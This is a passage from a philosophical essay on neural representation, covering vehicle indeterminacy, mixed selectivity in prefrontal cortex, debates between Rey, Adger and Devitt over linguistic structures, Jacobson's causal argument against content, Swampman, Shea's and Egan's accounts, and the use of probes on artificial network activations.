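We can say that the ring "comes back" in sleep, or that a goal is a recurrent pattern, only if we can tell when two bursts of activity are the same pattern. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that neuroscientists have no principled way to do this. Suppose a cell fires 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds after one flash of light, and 12, 28 and 90 milliseconds after the next. The responses are the same if what matters is the number of spikes in the first tenth of a second, but probably not if it is their timing. The problem gets worse with populations of cells, because no two brains have the same cells with the same connections, and even one brain's connections change over time.

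In practice, researchers ignore much of the detail. They smooth the timing of the spikes, average over trials, or look for activity in roughly the same area with roughly the same effect. Mace calls this *coarse-graining* and thinks it is a perfectly reasonable way to do science. But the patterns that remain may not be the ones the brain uses. A researcher might lump together patterns that the brain treats differently, or average away details it uses.

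Mace aims this argument at philosophers who think that vehicles are real even if their contents depend on our interests, but it may be a bigger problem for Jacobson. Someone who believes in content can say that two different patterns have the same content, just as "grey" means the same in print and in handwriting. But if a state represents by being an instance of a pattern, then what it represents depends on which pattern that is, so every choice about what to ignore could change what the state represents.

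One solution, as with the paint shop's scanner, is to look at what uses the pattern and count two bursts as the same if the cells that receive them respond in the same way. This is probably right in principle, but experimenters often don't know which cells receive a signal or what those cells are sensitive to.

### Two contents in one population

Even if we know which population to look at, it can seem to represent several things at once. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, give a simple example with two cells that both respond to two features, *X* and *Y*:

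*n*₁ = ½*X* + ½*Y* and *n*₂ = ½*X* − ½*Y*

If *X* is 6 and *Y* is 2, the cells fire at 4 and 2. Neither rate is enough to work out *X* or *Y*, since *n*₁ would also be 4 if *X* were 8 and *Y* were 0. But the two rates together give both features:

*X* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ and *Y* = *n*₁ − *n*₂

Their main real example is a 2013 study by Valerio Mante and his colleagues. Two macaques watched clouds of red and green dots for 750 milliseconds at a time and, depending on a cue, reported either the main direction in which the dots moved or their main colour. The researchers recorded more than 1,000 cells in the prefrontal cortex, most of which responded to more than one thing. Across the population, though, motion and colour varied along roughly perpendicular directions, as *X* and *Y* do in the example, and both were present whichever one the monkey had to report.

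Hacohen and Vishne think that this undermines theories on which nature alone determines content. They argue that representation is exclusive. If a state represents red, anything that isn't red makes it wrong, so it can't also represent leftward motion, because something moving left might be green. A state can have both contents only relative to different ways of considering it. Biology may supply those ways, for example by giving the state two functions, but it doesn't determine which one to use. Researchers choose one when they decide to study colour or motion, so Hacohen and Vishne conclude that what a neural state represents depends partly on the researchers.

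The conclusion doesn't follow if the two contents have different vehicles. A dot on a chart can show a date by its horizontal position and a price by its height. These are different properties of one dot, so it can show the right date and the wrong price. Similarly, the *sum* of the two cells' rates could represent *X* while the *difference* between them represents *Y*. Hacohen and Vishne themselves say that a population can misrepresent one feature while correctly representing another, which is what we would expect if there were two vehicles.

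Experiments can test whether the brain treats the two directions as separate. In Mante's experiment, both features influenced the monkey's choices, though the one it was supposed to ignore had only a small effect. This doesn't yet show that other cells pick up colour along one direction and motion along the other. If they do, the monkey's brain itself distinguishes the two vehicles, and researchers who study colour are only choosing which one to look at.

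## Whether the brain represents sentences or contains them

In the comments under *Anxiety about the internal*, Jacobson recalls hearing a neuroscientist talk at a conference about how people represent sentences in their heads. She asked whether he meant that we have brain states about the sentences on a page, which could be accurate or inaccurate, or that we have something like equivalents of the sentences in our heads. He emphatically chose the latter.

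Sentences suit Jacobson's view better than chairs do, because a person can silently say to herself the same sentence that she could say aloud or write down. So a brain might contain a token of a sentence in a fairly ordinary sense. But the neuroscientist didn't have to choose between saying that the brain represents sentences and saying that it contains them. Someone who misreads "causal" as "casual" has an equivalent of a sentence in her head, but not of the sentence on the page, and she is using it to find out what the page says.

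Jacobson also thinks that the thing in the head is about something, such as a cat's being on a mat. She denies only that it is about the sentence. This leaves open how the brain deals with the sentence's grammar, which linguists and philosophers have debated for decades. Linguists talk about "representations" of noun phrases and phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words, although the sound wave contains no noun phrases.

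### One string of words, two structures

Suppose Ann says of her sister, "She saw the man with the telescope." Ann means that her sister was looking through a telescope. Ben, who is listening, takes her to mean that the man had one. Their structures group the words differently:

- Ann: She [[saw the man] [with the telescope]]
- Ben: She [saw [the man with the telescope]]

In Ben's structure, "the man with the telescope" is a single noun phrase, so he could replace all of it with "him" and get "She saw him". Ann could replace only "the man", which would give "She saw him with the telescope".

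The order of the words doesn't show which grouping is right. If ⌢ means "followed by", then

(saw the man) ⌢ (with the telescope) = (saw) ⌢ (the man with the telescope)

Arithmetic without brackets, or a convention to replace them, has the same problem. The string 10 − 4 − 3 equals 3 if we group the first two numbers and 9 if we group the last two. If Ann didn't pause to make the grouping clearer, the sound that reached Ben fits both structures equally well, and we need to explain in what sense he got it wrong.

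### Hearing things that aren't there

The philosopher Georges Rey thinks that the brain computes over states that are about noun phrases and phonemes, and that noun phrases and phonemes don't exist. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview With Georges Rey*, he compares words to the Kanizsa triangle, a figure in which people see a white triangle that nobody has drawn. There is no triangle in the viewer's brain either, only a representation of one. Rey (2006), in *Conventions, Intuitions and Linguistic Inexistents*, describes the existence of spoken noun phrases as an extremely stable illusion. He calls this view "Folieism".

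On this view, a hearer's states have satisfaction conditions that the world almost never meets, so these representations must be "systematically inaccurate", as Gabe Dupre puts it in his review of Rey's book *Representation of Language*.

Rey thinks that linguists who say that words themselves are in the brain make a mistake like confusing dogs with the word "dogs". His example is voicing, the feature that distinguishes the first sound of "gap" from that of "cap". He complains that Chomsky treats voicing both as something in the brain and as a feature of a sound, and says that it can't be both.

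Rey says in the interview that people can understand each other even if there are no words. A speaker only has to intend to utter a word, because people are built to work out from the sound waves what she intended. Michael Devitt, another philosopher, objected that on Rey's view communication seems to rest on "miraculous guesses", a charge that Rey quotes and rejects. Rey's explanation seems adequate, since two people looking at a Kanizsa figure can agree about where the triangle's corners are even though there is no triangle.

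If there have never been any noun phrases, it is harder to say what makes a state be about them, since they can't have had effects on people. Dupre considers whether it could be enough that they *would* cause the state if they existed. This might work for perfect cubes, since we can imagine a world that has some. But people also hear sentences as ungrammatical, and Dupre finds it hard to say what the world would have to be like for that perception to be accurate. Another option is that the states get their content from their role in the brain's computations, much as "and" gets its meaning from the inferences it licenses. Dupre replies that saying the states represent something would then add nothing to the computational explanation.

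### Structures that aren't about anything

The linguist David Adger thinks that Rey has misunderstood what linguists mean by "linguistic representation". In *What are Linguistic Representations?* (2021), he argues that the term usually just means a linguistic structure. He traces this usage to a change in the 1950s. Earlier linguists such as Zellig Harris started from recorded speech and used symbols to stand for its properties, so their representations were *of* something. In work from 1955, Noam Chomsky instead described systems that generate structures by their own rules, with further rules that map the structures of one system onto those of another. He still called these systems "levels of representation", although their structures no longer came from the sounds. Adger thinks such a structure isn't about an utterance, just as the bonding of hydrogen with oxygen isn't about water.

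Chomsky himself writes, in a passage about theories of vision that Adger quotes, that "representation" in this sense "is not to be understood relationally", and he extends the point to language. The philosopher John Collins defends a similar position. He argues in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that a theory of the language faculty specifies a function that pairs sound with meaning, not a content that the mind represents. He denies that computation requires representations in the philosopher's sense.

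Rey objects that something can be "in the mind" without being in the brain, as ghosts are when people think about them. But ordinary speakers don't think about noun phrases the way they think about ghosts. Adger claims that part of the mind is made of linguistic structures. In an earlier draft, he uses the example of T, the element of a sentence that carries its tense. When someone says to herself that Lilly jumped, her mental state "involves T", but "it is not about T".

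This is close to what Jacobson's neuroscientist said, but Adger isn't defending her view. The neuroscientist holds that a brain state represents a thing by being an instance of it, whereas Adger holds that the brain has an instance of a structure, which needn't represent anything. For example, if Ann silently composes a sentence that nobody has ever said, there is no original that her structure could be a copy of.

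Adger still has to explain how sounds lead to structures. Rey argues that the brain can respond directly only to physical properties of its surroundings, and that being a noun phrase isn't one of them. He thinks hearing and grammar therefore need a "common coin", which only states about noun phrases can provide. Adger answers that a physical process can turn a sound into a state that the grammar can use, without that state being about anything. He cites a 2013 experiment by Mahdi Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues on babies born prematurely. Areas of the babies' brains associated with language responded strongly to the difference between "b" and "g", but not to the difference between male and female voices, which is acoustically much larger. Rats showed the opposite pattern.

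The experiment supports Adger on consonants, though he admits that much less is known about how this works for syntax. A reviewer of Rey's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who shares Chomsky's view, suggests that the systems don't need a common format if there are procedures for converting the structures of one into those of another. Richard Kayne, for example, proposed an algorithm that derives word order from hierarchical structure. But any such procedure has to give Ann's structure and Ben's the same word order, so a hearer who starts from the sound has to choose between two structures, even though each structure yields only one order.

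### Sentences in the air

Devitt disagrees with both Rey and Adger, because he thinks there are noun phrases outside the head. In his chapter of Barber's *Epistemology of Language* (2003), he argues that a grammar is a theory of what speakers produce, not of the ability that produces it. Scientists know, for instance, that the angle between a honeybee's waggling run and the vertical matches the angle between the direction of the food and that of the sun. This is a rule about dances. They don't know how the bee follows it, and the bee's brain may not contain the rule. Devitt thinks the rules of grammar are similarly true of sounds in the air and ink on paper.

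He thinks being a noun phrase is a "high-level" property that a sound has because of its relations to other things. He doesn't claim that anyone could find a noun phrase by examining a sound wave, so the failure to find one there isn't a decisive objection. Similarly, a banknote can be worth ten pounds even though a chemist couldn't find its value by analysing the paper.

Slezak (2007), in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, argues that this account reintroduces the mind. He says that without minds that treat them as symbols, speakers' noises would be, in Barry Smith's words, "no more than inarticulate gurgling or throat clearing". He also points out that Devitt's grammar covers sentences that nobody has ever uttered, which are not physical sounds. Devitt replies to this kind of objection that a grammar works like a scientific law, specifying what properties a sentence would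 have if someone produced it.

Slezak is right that sounds have grammatical properties only because of minds, but it doesn't follow that the properties belong to minds. A banknote's value belongs to the note, even though it depends on what people think and do.

Slezak also rejects Devitt's distinction between rules that a speaker represents and rules that her brain merely embodies, as a mechanical calculator embodies the rules of arithmetic. For Slezak, "what is embodied is ipso facto represented". This is a legitimate use of the word, and he and Adger both think Chomsky always meant this. (Devitt and Rey read Chomsky differently, and each side has passages to quote.) But if a rule counts as represented just because something embodies it, we can't infer from its being represented whether any state could be wrong, so we can't use Slezak's definition to settle what happened to Ben.

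### What went wrong with Ben's parse?

A *parse* is the structure that a hearer or reader assigns to a string of words. The three views describe Ben's like this:

| | What Ben's parse is | What is wrong with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rey | A state about a noun phrase, "the man with the telescope" | There is no such noun phrase, and it isn't what Ann intended |
| Adger, Chomsky and Collins | A structure in Ben | It differs from Ann's |
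| Devitt | A way of taking Ann's words | Her words really have the other structure |

Rey's view faces a difficulty. If all perception of noun phrases is inaccurate, then Ben would have been wrong about the sound even if he had understood Ann perfectly, so this inaccuracy can't distinguish a misparse from a good parse. Rey can appeal to Ann's intention instead. Someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lived in Oxford Street is mistaken even though Holmes didn't exist, because Conan Doyle put him in Baker Street. Similarly, Ben can be mistaken about a sentence that doesn't exist if Ann intended it to have a different structure. This is a good reply, but it makes the error we wanted to explain an error about Ann.

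Devitt's view gives the simplest verdict, but it needs something to determine which structure Ann's words have. Devitt (2023), in *Linguistic Luck*, says that a speaker's words need disambiguation when more than one rule of the language governs an expression. English allows both groupings, so the thought Ann was expressing presumably decides between them, which means that Devitt also has to look at Ann's mind here. His view differs more from the others if Ann makes a slip and says "the telescope with the man". If Ben parses these words correctly, he is right about what she said, even if he has the wrong structure for what she meant to say.

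Adger's view works best for another kind of misparse, one that doesn't depend on the speaker. Most people who read "The old man the boats" get stuck because they take "man" as a noun and then can't fit in "the boats". The sentence means that old people crew the boats. Adger explains that the reader has picked the noun "man", which is more frequent, but the grammar can build a structure for these words only with the verb. We can explain why the reader gets stuck without saying that any of her states is false.

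Adger explains reactions to ungrammatical sentences in the same way. English speakers reject "Which woman did you wonder when left?", though they can guess that it asks which woman's time of leaving you wondered about. He says they reject it because their grammar can't build a structure that connects "which woman" with "left" in the required way. They needn't first have a state with the content *this is ungrammatical*, so Adger avoids Dupre's puzzle about what would make such a state accurate.

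But Ben doesn't get stuck. His structure is complete and grammatical, and it makes sense. Its only defect is that it differs from Ann's, and such a difference isn't always an error. If Ben had thought of the same words himself while writing a detective story, his structure would still have differed from hers, but neither of them would have been wrong.

The difference is an error because Ben is using his structure to find out what Ann said. That gives the structure a target, as a driver's use of a map does. Ben's parse is then correct if, for every string of words *w* in the sentence,

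*w* is a unit in Ben's structure if and only if *w* is a unit in Ann's

"With the telescope" is a unit in both structures, but "saw the man" is a unit only in Ann's, and "the man with the telescope" only in Ben's. So Ben's parse fails this condition, though it is right about part of the sentence. The condition requires only that Ann and Ben both have structures, which Adger already believes, and not that there be noun phrases in the air or non-existent ones.

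Adger could reply that the structure still isn't about anything, and that only Ben's belief about what Ann said is false. His claim allows this, since he doesn't deny that people's thoughts about Zeus or Chomsky are about something. But Ben may have no opinion about how Ann's words were grouped. He may just start looking for a man with a telescope. To explain why he is looking for the wrong man, we have to compare the structure that guided him with Ann's.

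### Choosing between parses

Dupre thinks that views like Adger's have trouble with theories on which the brain understands speech by testing hypotheses, because a hypothesis can be false. Adger himself says that a hearer considers and rejects words as the sentence goes on.

Suppose that Ben's brain weighs the two structures by their probabilities. Let *A* be Ann's structure, *B* Ben's and *w* the words. By Bayes' theorem,

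P(*A* | *w*) / P(*B* | *w*) = [P(*w* | *A*) / P(*w* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)]

Both structures produce exactly these words, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and hearing the words doesn't favour either structure. If Ann has just mentioned two men, one of whom was carrying a telescope, Ben might start with a probability of 0.7 for *B* and 0.3 for *A*. He will choose *B* and be wrong, although nothing in his brain has malfunctioned.

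If these numbers are probabilities, they are probabilities *that Ann meant* one thing or the other, so Rey is right that the process involves states with satisfaction conditions. Adger could say instead that the numbers are only strengths, and that the stronger structure wins. That would explain which structure Ben ends up with, but not why it is useful for a mention of two men to strengthen *B*. It is useful because speakers who have just mentioned two men often go on to say which one they mean, so strengthening *B* makes the winning structure more likely to match theirs.

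A structure in Ben's brain can explain how his misparse happened and what he did next, but it counts as a misparse only because that structure had to match Ann's. Ann's structure had no such condition to meet. If she had grouped the words as Ben did, she would have been saying something else, not misunderstanding herself.

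## Whether content explains what a neural state does

Ben would have looked for a man with a telescope whatever Ann had meant, because what he did next depended on the structure in his own head. Jacobson's most general argument against content starts from observations like this. If a state would have the same effects whatever it was about, its content doesn't seem to explain those effects.

### The cake and the dopamine

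Suppose someone grabs a piece of chocolate cake. A neuroscientist might say that she saw or smelled something that had reliably gone with cake in the past. This set off a burst of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release when things go better than expected, and the burst helped to start the movement of her arm. Her friends would just say that she wanted cake, which is a desire with a content. In *Anxiety about the internal*, Jacobson asks whether the desire and its content add a cause to the neuroscientist's story. Her argument goes roughly like this:

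1. Theories of content make a state's content depend on its history or on its relations to things outside the head.
2. What a neural state causes depends on its present physical properties.
3. The history and the outside relations add no causal powers to those properties.
4. So content adds nothing to what the state causes.

Jacobson illustrates the first premise with Jesse Prinz's theory that a concept's content is the class of things to which its original causes belonged. If a child formed a concept when she first encountered chocolate cake at a party, that encounter helps to determine what she wants thirty years later. But the party can move her arm today only through the traces it left in her brain, and a full description of her brain already includes those. Similarly, Jacobson says we can trace the path from the frog's sighting of a speck to the flick of its tongue without knowing how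 frogs evolved.

Jacobson doesn't conclude that we should stop talking about desires. A birthday cake might be a perfect gift and also give the recipient a rash. Its ingredients cause the rash, but whether it is a perfect gift depends on its place in a social setting. She thinks that explanations by desires often concern a social setting too. If we hear ambulances and see a woman running, we can explain her running by saying that she is a nurse and the hospital needs her, without describing anything inside her.

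The rash is a convenient example, though. If the recipient also wrote a thank-you letter, a chemist couldn't explain why by analysing the cake, because the explanation has to mention that it was a gift. This doesn't undermine the second premise, since the gift affected her only through her brain. But it does suggest that facts about history and surroundings can matter to some explanations even when they add no force to the thing being explained.

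### How this differs from Kim's problem

Jacobson says that her argument might seem inspired by Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion problem*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental properties are not identical to physical properties.
3. Events don't generally have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets strike at once.
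4. So mental properties don't cause physical events.

Kim's problem arises because a desire and a burst of neural activity are rival candidates for the cause of the same movement. Jacobson thinks her argument prevents this rivalry, because theories of content add conditions for its being true that someone wants cake, but don't add a second cause of the movement.

The two arguments also differ in scope. Kim's would apply even to a mental property that depended entirely on the present state of the brain, as long as it wasn't identical to a physical property. Critics worry that it would also imply that hearts can't cause anything by being pumps. Jacobson's argument doesn't imply this, because pumping is something a heart is physically doing now. But for the same reason, it wouldn't apply to any part of content that was wholly in the head.

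### Swampman reaches for the cake

Donald Davidson described a case in 1987 that seems to suit this argument well. In the passage that *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) quotes, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes.

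If Swampman faces a chocolate cake in Davidson's kitchen, light from it reaches his eyes, his brain releases dopamine, and his hand moves toward it exactly as Davidson's would have. But no cake helped create any of his concepts, and he has no ancestors for natural selection to have shaped. Historical theories of content, including most versions of teleosemantics, therefore imply that he doesn't want cake.

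Jacobson can accept this verdict. Charles Wolverton, one of her readers, couldn't see how Davidson could deny Swampman knowledge if brain structures completely determine behavior. Jacobson answered that the differences Davidson listed are relational, and that Swampman won't have Davidson's parents either. Swampman's hand still reaches the cake without any of these relations.

Other philosophers use the case to argue against historical theories. They think Swampman obviously sees and plans, and conclude that representation doesn't require a history. *What really lives in the swamp?*, a paper by Andrew Richmond, sets out Millikan's reply. She thinks sciences study *real kinds*, groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so that what we learn about some of them is likely to hold for the rest. People are alike because they share an evolutionary history. Swampman is like them by accident,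 so he doesn't belong to the kinds cognitive science studies and can't show what those kinds require.

This is a good reply to the attempted refutation, but it doesn't affect Jacobson's use of the case. Her argument requires only that Swampman would still reach without the history, not that he has representations. Richmond defends this way of using thought experiments. If a physics student thinks that quantum mechanics needs conscious observers, a teacher could ask her to imagine a laboratory popping into existence in a universe without consciousness. The usual explanations of its results would still succeed, so consciousness can't have been contributing to those explanations. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they destroy part of an animal's brain and find that the animal can still do a task. Neither argument requires the laboratory or the animal to be typical of its kind.

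Whether history matters, however, depends on what we want to explain. It doesn't matter if we want to know why the hand moved. It does matter if we want to know why the states that guide Davidson's hand are so well suited to kitchens, because he learned about cakes and cupboards, and that learning shaped his brain. Swampman's brain suits his kitchen equally well, but only by an enormous coincidence.

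### Explaining success and failure

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, accepts that we can often pick out the causes of behavior in neural terms. But he thinks we won't understand why a certain pattern of activity produces a certain kind of behavior unless we take the activity to be about things in the environment. He mainly wants to explain *task functions*, his term for outcomes that a system brings about robustly and that evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilized. For example, a person's arm muscles contract differently each time she reaches for food, but she usually gets it.

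On Shea's account, an inner state's content comes from the conditions that figure directly in such an explanation. For a state R that carries information about a condition C, he distinguishes two kinds of content:

- R has the *directive* content *produce C* if its producing C helps to explain how the system performs its task functions.
- R has the *descriptive* content *C obtains* if C's obtaining when R occurs helps to explain this, other than through R's producing C.

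In the case of the cake, one state might have the directive content *get sugar*, and another the directive content *move the right hand* to a certain place. But a single state can also have both directive and descriptive content. When a person lifts an arm out to the side, muscles in her legs and pelvis tense to keep her balanced. They tense before she could have sensed that the arm was up, so they must be responding to the command that raises it. The command has the directive content that the arm go up. On Shea's account, it also has the descriptive content that the arm will shortly be up, because the balancing movements work only if the arm does go up.

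Suppose that a friend grabs her arm just as she starts to lift it. The command is the same and her leg muscles tense as usual, but this time they push her off balance. A physiologist who described only the command and the muscles would give the same account of both occasions. To explain why she stumbled on only one of them, we have to mention whether her arm went up.

On Shea's account, Swampman would have no content at first but could acquire some as he found out what worked in Davidson's house, since learning and survival can stabilise outcomes. Shea uses content to explain a pattern of success, and Swampman doesn't have one yet. That is why wanting cake could explain his reach in a few months' time but not his physically identical reach today, odd as this may seem.

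So Shea's answer gives content a different explanatory role, without the extra causal power that Jacobson denies it. Jacobson already allows that desires can explain actions by placing people among social and other norms, but whether a woman stays on her feet doesn't depend on what her community thinks.

### Is matching the world a cause?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make a stronger claim than Shea's. As we saw, they think that the similarity between a rat's map and its maze causes the rat to succeed. The simplest version of their argument needs only two maps and two mazes:

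| Rat's map | Food in the maze | What the rat does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food on the left | On the left | Turns left | Finds food |
| Food on the left | On the right | Turns left | Finds nothing |
| Food on the right | On the left | Turns right | Finds nothing |
| Food on the right | On the right | Turns right | Finds food |

The map alone settles which way the rat turns. But if the food is equally likely to be on either side, whichever map the rat has, then

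P(food | left map) = P(food | right map) = ½

P(food | map matches maze) = 1

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski appeal to two requirements that Woodward places on causal relations. Such a relation should be systematic, so that particular values of the cause go with particular values of the effect, and stable when background conditions change. The match between map and maze meets both requirements as a cause of finding food, but the map's structure meets neither, because switching maps can help, harm or make no difference, depending on the maze.

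Defenders of structural representation also have a more direct reply to Jacobson. *Neural Representations Unobserved* explains that, on their view, the physical shape of a vehicle both drives behavior and largely determines what the vehicle represents. If so, her first premise is false of the part of content that the shape determines, because the shape is in the head now and Swampman would have it too.

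This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover the map's target. The map's shape doesn't determine the target, and Jacobson can repeat her argument about whatever does.

*Neural Representations Unobserved* also claims that changing the similarity between a vehicle and its target changes the vehicle's content. That can't be right in general. If an experimenter moves the food from left to right, the rat's map becomes inaccurate, but it still specifies that the food is on the left. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore show that accuracy is relevant to success, not that content itself is. This may be enough for them, because a map can't be accurate unless it has accuracy conditions.

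Jacobson could say that the rat succeeds because the pattern in its neural map matches the pattern in the maze, and that calling this match "accuracy" adds nothing. But a failing rat's map, like the driver's, may perfectly match some other place, so to explain the failure we have to single out the maze the rat is in.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan agrees that explaining success requires mentioning the environment, but denies that it requires content. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan (2026) claims that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

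Her account of the reach would begin with mathematics. Egan cites work on motor control in which the brain subtracts one vector from another. Suppose that the cake is 50 centimetres to the right of some reference point and 30 in front of it, and the hand is 20 to the right and 10 in front. Then

(50, 30) − (20, 10) = (30, 20)

so the hand has to move 30 centimetres right and 20 forward. A neuroscientist can pair patterns of firing with these vectors in such a way that the patterns for the first two lead to the pattern for the third. The patterns then have *mathematical content*, because they represent the numbers that the function takes and gives. Egan sees little point in asking whether they *really* represent vectors. The pairing is justified if it captures how the causes are organised.

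The subtraction is defined without reference to cake, so the theory also has what Egan calls an *ecological component*, which consists of general facts about the organism's normal surroundings. One such fact might be that the first pattern reliably varies with the position of whatever the person is looking at. Together, the function and these facts explain why subtracting vectors gets the hand to the cake. If the neuroscientist adds that the first pattern represents the cake's position, she is giving what Egan calls a *gloss*, an informal characterisation. The gloss is useful because it lets her classify reaches as accurate or mistaken, depending on whether the usual kind of thing caused the pattern. But on Egan's view, neural states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss.

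Egan's view is unusual in that it doesn't require theorists to choose one real content for the frog's state. They may interpret the state as meaning *fly* when studying the frog's place in its environment, *food* when studying how the frog survives, and *small dark moving thing* when studying how its prey-catching mechanism works.

Egan, in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that Shea's account doesn't need content either. She thinks he needs pragmatic considerations to get determinate contents, and that content serves only heuristic purposes even in his own theory. In the example of the woman whose friend held her arm, the arm normally rises when the command to lift it is sent, her balancing movements depend on this, and this time the arm stayed down. These facts seem to explain her stumble completely. Adding that the command was false doesn't explain anything more about why she stumbled.

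This is the best objection to Shea, but it is less clear that the *standard* by which the woman failed comes from the theorist. A reader called Wolfgang complained to Egan that theorists start from capacities that they already describe in terms of meaning, such as knowing where an object is. Egan replied that this is true of what they want to explain, but that the explanation itself needn't be in those terms. She is right. An explanation of why a joke is funny needn't be funny either. Still, stumbling is bad for the woman whether or not any theorist studies balance. The organism can supply a standard of success even if calling its states true or false is a gloss.

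Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that Egan can't keep content outside the theory. Experimenters find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with something they provisionally treat as its content. They may then revise both, for example by deciding that the timing of a cell's spikes matters as well as their rate. Egan holds that vehicles are real but their contents are a gloss. Mace and Roskies think this is inconsistent, because the contents helped to identify the vehicles.

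Egan partly answers this objection by saying that a theorist can test which features of the world a state tracks without presupposing any interpretation of it, and that such a correlation belongs to the ecological component. Something can also help us find a thing without being part of it. The objection is stronger if theorists with different interests would divide the same activity into different vehicles and nothing in the brain favours one division. Shagrir raises a similar worry in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, that if cognitive content is a gloss and helped to determine which computation a brain performs, the computation would be partly a gloss too.

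### What the notion of representation is for

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks that philosophers are usually too quick to assume that when neuroscientists explain things by talking about representations, the explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain. Philosophers then try to define the property. Richmond proposes to ask instead what the notion of representation enables scientists to do. He calls this approach *methodological nominalism*. It allows that the property may exist, but denies that we need to define it to understand the explanations.

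He answers that the notion helps scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers say that a pin and slot inside it represent an irregularity in the moon's motion. Describing the parts this way lets them use what they know about the moon to work out what the gears do, without settling whether the gears represent the moon in any deep sense.

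Similarly, suppose a mouse walks three metres east and four metres north, then heads straight home. Home is three metres west and four metres south of it, at a distance of √(3² + 4²), or five metres. If the mouse regularly gets this right, the relation between its outward and homeward paths is also a rough model of what its brain does with its input. As Richmond puts it, "we use the environment to model the brain".

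Misrepresentation then becomes a kind of idealisation. A mineralogist may call a crystal imperfect if it departs from the structure she is trying to describe. A neuroscientist may likewise say that a face-recognition area misrepresents a stimulus if its response departs from the pattern she wants to model, perhaps because the person was tired. She can set such cases aside, or model them if they form an interesting pattern, as when people see faces in electrical outlets.

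Richmond warns against turning this into a theory of what representation is, because one person's hippocampus is an excellent model of another's, and on such a theory they would represent each other. He also thinks his approach could help Egan. Her critics say she must either deny that representations exist or accept an ordinary definition of them, but someone who offers no account of what a representation is doesn't face this dilemma.

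Richmond seems right about many scientific disputes. When neuroscientists argue about whether an area represents faces or some broader category, they are often arguing about which tasks a model of that area has to cover. But his proposal doesn't explain the mouse's own success. The mouse gets home or gets lost whether or not anyone models its brain, and we would still want to know why the geometry of a field is such a good model of what happens inside the mouse. Richmond mentions that evolution can impress the structure of an environment on a brain, but unlike Shea, he doesn't make this part of how representational explanation works.

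### Does exhibiting explain any more?

Jacobson's causal argument also counts against her own kind of representation. Suppose Davidson once saw a crimson scarf, and Swampman's brain contains a trace identical to the one it left in Davidson's. If representing the scarf requires being a copy of it, Swampman's trace doesn't represent it, because no scarf helped produce the trace. But the trace will affect what Swampman does exactly as Davidson's would affect what Davidson does, so a copy's history makes no more difference to behavior than a desire's history does.

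She could reply that representing requires only realising a pattern. Swampman's brain does realise the pattern, and this has effects. But the effects would be the same if nothing else in the world had that pattern. Whether the trace shares the pattern with a scarf depends on something outside Swampman's head, and by her own third premise such facts add no causal powers. She avoids this problem only where the brain state is itself an instance of what it represents, as a pain is an instance of pain, since it then needs no counterpart outside. For scarves and metal bars, the argument gives her no reason to prefer samples to contents.

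Egan's view leaves the most room for the idea that neural states only exhibit things, since she holds that no neural state is accurate or inaccurate apart from a gloss. But she could say that no neural state is a sample of anything apart from a gloss, since the theorist may also choose which property a burst of firing is a sample of. Richmond's proposal is compatible with neural states exhibiting what they represent but doesn't support that idea, because he doesn't say what representations are. For Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, exhibiting a structure is essential, but the structure explains a rat's success only together with the maze it has to match.

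On Shea's view, a state that helps to explain success cannot represent only by exhibiting what it represents. The command to lift the arm is an instance of the same pattern whether or not the friend catches hold of the arm, but the woman stumbles on one of these occasions. If the command only exhibited that pattern, it would be equally good on both.

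## Reading network activations as representations

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes on a result, its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Researchers can record every activation, then run the same input again and change a single number along the way. A physiologist studying what the command to lift an arm represents can't repeat exactly the same command with one cell altered. If better recordings and cleaner interventions could settle whether inner states have content, they should be able to settle it in these networks.

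### Probes, comparisons and edits

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. Suppose a layer has two units with activations *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the property is whether a picture shows a cat. A *linear* probe looks for weights that make

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *b*

positive for pictures of cats and negative for other pictures. If it also works for new pictures, the activations carry information about cats, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

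Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish whether a state carries information from whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later processing could use, and whether later processing actually uses it. An accurate linear probe shows that the network's activations carry the information and suggests that its format is usable. It can't show that the network uses the information, because the probe isn't part of the network.

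A probe can't show that an activation is wrong either, since a misleading state can carry as much information as any other. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who wears glasses that flip the image and at first reaches to the wrong side. Similarly, if someone reversed the activations that distinguish cats from other things, a new probe would learn the reversed code and do just as well. But the network would now misidentify cats, because its later layers learned the old code.

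A second method compares networks with each other, much as Kriegeskorte and his colleagues compared monkeys with people. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as networks get larger and better, the similarities among their activations match more closely, even when one network processes text and the other images. They proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, according to which networks converge because they all approximate the same underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such a match doesn't determine what either network represents. For instance, it doesn't settle whether the frog represents a fly or a pellet. Two networks could also match because they learned the same mistake from the same texts.

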